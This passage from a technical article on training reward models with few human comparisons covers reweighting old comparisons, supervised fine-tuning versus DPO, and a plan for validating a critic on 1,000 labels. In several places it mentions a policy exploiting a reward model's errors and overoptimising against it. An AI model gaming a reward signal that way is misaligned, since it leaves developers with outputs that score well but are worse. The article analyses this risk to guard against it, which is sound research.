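In the earlier example, the worse reward model (α = 0.3, β = 0.15) had lost all its gains by 55 nats. With four critics, the formula predicts a gold reward of +1.5 at the same distance. This is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every new critic is as good as the first and that the policy can safely continue from where it stopped. Meeting the first assumption requires a full set of new comparisons for each critic, and Wolf and colleagues' results contradict the second.

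*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to collect comparisons in batches. It shows that with a fixed dataset of n comparisons, error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Comparing outputs from the policy as it improves can reduce error much faster, but only if the first batch is large enough to contain some information about the best policy. Splitting a very small budget into several batches could leave the first one too small.

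*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a deployed system, reports that each new batch of preference data consistently improved its reward models' accuracy on that batch but did little to improve their accuracy on earlier batches.

### Reweighting old comparisons

If no new labels are available, a developer can give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply each comparison's training loss by

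(π(A) × π(B)) / (π₀(A) × π₀(B))

where A and B are the two outputs, π is the current policy and π₀ is the base policy that wrote them. If A is now three times as likely as it was and B half as likely, the comparison's weight is 1.5. The researchers retrain the reward model with these weights, then continue training the policy against it.

They measured how often a gold model preferred the policy's output to a reference answer:

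| Policy and task | DPO | PPO or GRPO | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Much of the improvement may come from moving the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each stage, rather than from the weights. In a test with a single random seed, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers also raised each weight to the power 0.001, so a pair of outputs that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely kept about 90% of its weight.

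Reweighting can't supply information that the old comparisons lack. For example, if none of them contains an answer with invented sources, reweighting them won't train the critic to score such answers low. Ackermann and colleagues also found that, with few comparisons, DPO and a weighted version of it did better than the reinforcement-learning methods.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's responses throughout PPO training. It reports faster training and better results on a separate evaluation set.

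### Starting with a stronger critic

Preference pretraining improves a critic most when comparisons are scarce, and the benefit can carry over to the policy. Training against the pretrained critics of Dou and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.5% to 70.5%. But Dou's team fine-tuned these critics on about 150,000 labelled examples, so the result is weak evidence of what a team with 1,000 could achieve. *GFRIEND* (2025), which is closer to that case, reports that a language-model judge trained on few examples can match reward models trained on large datasets.

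A developer can also use a public reward model without further training and use all their comparisons to test it. If its true accuracy on the developer's task is 65%, about 65 comparisons are enough to distinguish it from chance.

### Doing without a critic

The simplest alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to reproduce good outputs. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared it with preference training in more than 1,000 runs, using budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Below 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning alone worked best. With larger budgets, combining the two methods worked better, usually when most of the examples were comparisons. On three of the four tasks, using 5,000 examples with a quarter for supervised fine-tuning did as well as using 20,000 with three-quarters for supervised fine-tuning.

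This doesn't prove that a team with 1,000 comparisons should fine-tune on the preferred outputs. The supervised examples were purpose-written demonstrations, which can be much better than the preferred output in a pair. The models were pretrained but had not yet learned to follow instructions, so they had more to gain from demonstrations than a typical base policy. The alternatives were DPO and a similar method, not training against a separate critic.

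The preferred outputs also limit how much the policy can improve. If both outputs in each pair come from the base policy, the better one averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. A policy that imitated the preferred outputs perfectly would gain that much, or 0.34 if 20% of the labels were wrong at random. With 1,000 examples, the gain would probably be smaller. But 0.56 is about what best-of-16 achieves with a 60%-accurate critic whose errors are pure noise, and training on the preferred outputs leaves no critic for the policy to exploit.

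This limit still applies to DPO if the preferred outputs never change. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred outputs when the rejected ones come from the current policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that correcting for length did not stop DPO from overoptimising.

With more data, training a separate critic often works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that DPO on new outputs labelled by a preference model beat DPO on a fixed dataset at every model size tested. This is surprising, because a critic can't contain more information about preferences than the comparisons it learned from. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches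 give the same policy under idealised conditions, including that the critic and the policy can represent the same reward functions.

One view is that critics have an advantage when judging an output is simpler than producing one, because a simpler rule takes less data to learn. If so, a critic should help less on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Even when judging is simpler, learning to do it may take a lot of data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that DPO performed well with relatively few carefully chosen pairs, but reward models needed about 40,000 to match training on the complete dataset.

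### A plan for 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a team has 1,000 comparisons of its base policy's outputs, each for a different prompt, and wants to train a reward model. Confirming an accuracy of 55% takes about 620 comparisons and leaves 380 for training. Confirming 60% takes about 150 and leaves 850.

The first split makes little sense. A critic that reaches 55% accuracy when trained on most of the data will probably do worse when trained on 380 comparisons, and if its accuracy fell to 52%, the check would need 3,900 held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models reached only about 56% with 2,000 comparisons, so a team using a similar model should expect its critic to fail the check. A team using a newer model with preference pretraining has more reason to hope for 60% or more, and can hold out 150 comparisons. The critic passes if it ranks at least 85 of them correctly.

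If the team has not yet spent its whole labelling budget, it can check the critic more cheaply by testing what the critic is for. It trains the critic on part of the data, uses it for best-of-16, and asks people to compare the chosen outputs with fresh outputs from the base policy. Picking the best of 16 magnifies a small advantage. The table assumes normally distributed rewards and errors unrelated to quality:

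| Critic's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 150 held-out pairs | Best-of-16's win rate over the base policy | Labels needed to confirm that win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 12% | 53% | 1,600 |
| 55% | 34% | 58% | 250 |
| 60% | 79% | 65% | 65 |
| 65% | 98% | 72% | 30 |

A team could train on 750 comparisons and keep 250 labels for this test. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a 55%-accurate critic, whereas ordinary pairs would require 620 labels for the same chance. The test also includes the effect of any exploitable errors that best-of-16 commonly finds, but it doesn't show whether a larger N or a long reinforcement-learning run would be safe.

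If all 1,000 labels are already on ordinary pairs, cross-validation can make better use of them. The team divides the comparisons into five groups, trains five critics on 800 comparisons each, and tests each critic on the 200 it didn't train on. This uses every comparison for both training and testing, and the team can then train a final critic on all 1,000. If the 1,000 test results were independent, they would give a 94% chance of detecting an accuracy of 55%.

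Any two of the critics share 600 training comparisons, so they are not quite independent. The team can correct for this with a version of the label-shuffling test described earlier, flipping labels at random and retraining the critics each time.

Cross-validation recovers most of the data that a single split would waste, but it can't make the final critic better than 1,000 comparisons allow. It estimates the average accuracy of critics trained on 800 comparisons, not the accuracy of the final critic. If the team also uses the results to choose between training methods, the chosen method's accuracy will look too high. All the test pairs come from the base policy, so the results don't show how the critic will score the outputs of an optimised policy.

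If cross-validation can't distinguish the critic from chance, its accuracy is probably below about 55%. Even if its errors were harmless, using a 54%-accurate critic to pick the best of 16 outputs would gain only 0.22 standard deviations and require generating 16 times as many outputs. The team should leave this critic out. It could instead check a public reward model on the same comparisons, or fine-tune on the preferred outputs and ask people to compare the result with the base policy.

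If neither option produces a measurable improvement, or if the team can't afford the labels to find out, the team should keep the base policy unchanged. The 1,000 comparisons can still serve as the first batch of a larger dataset.
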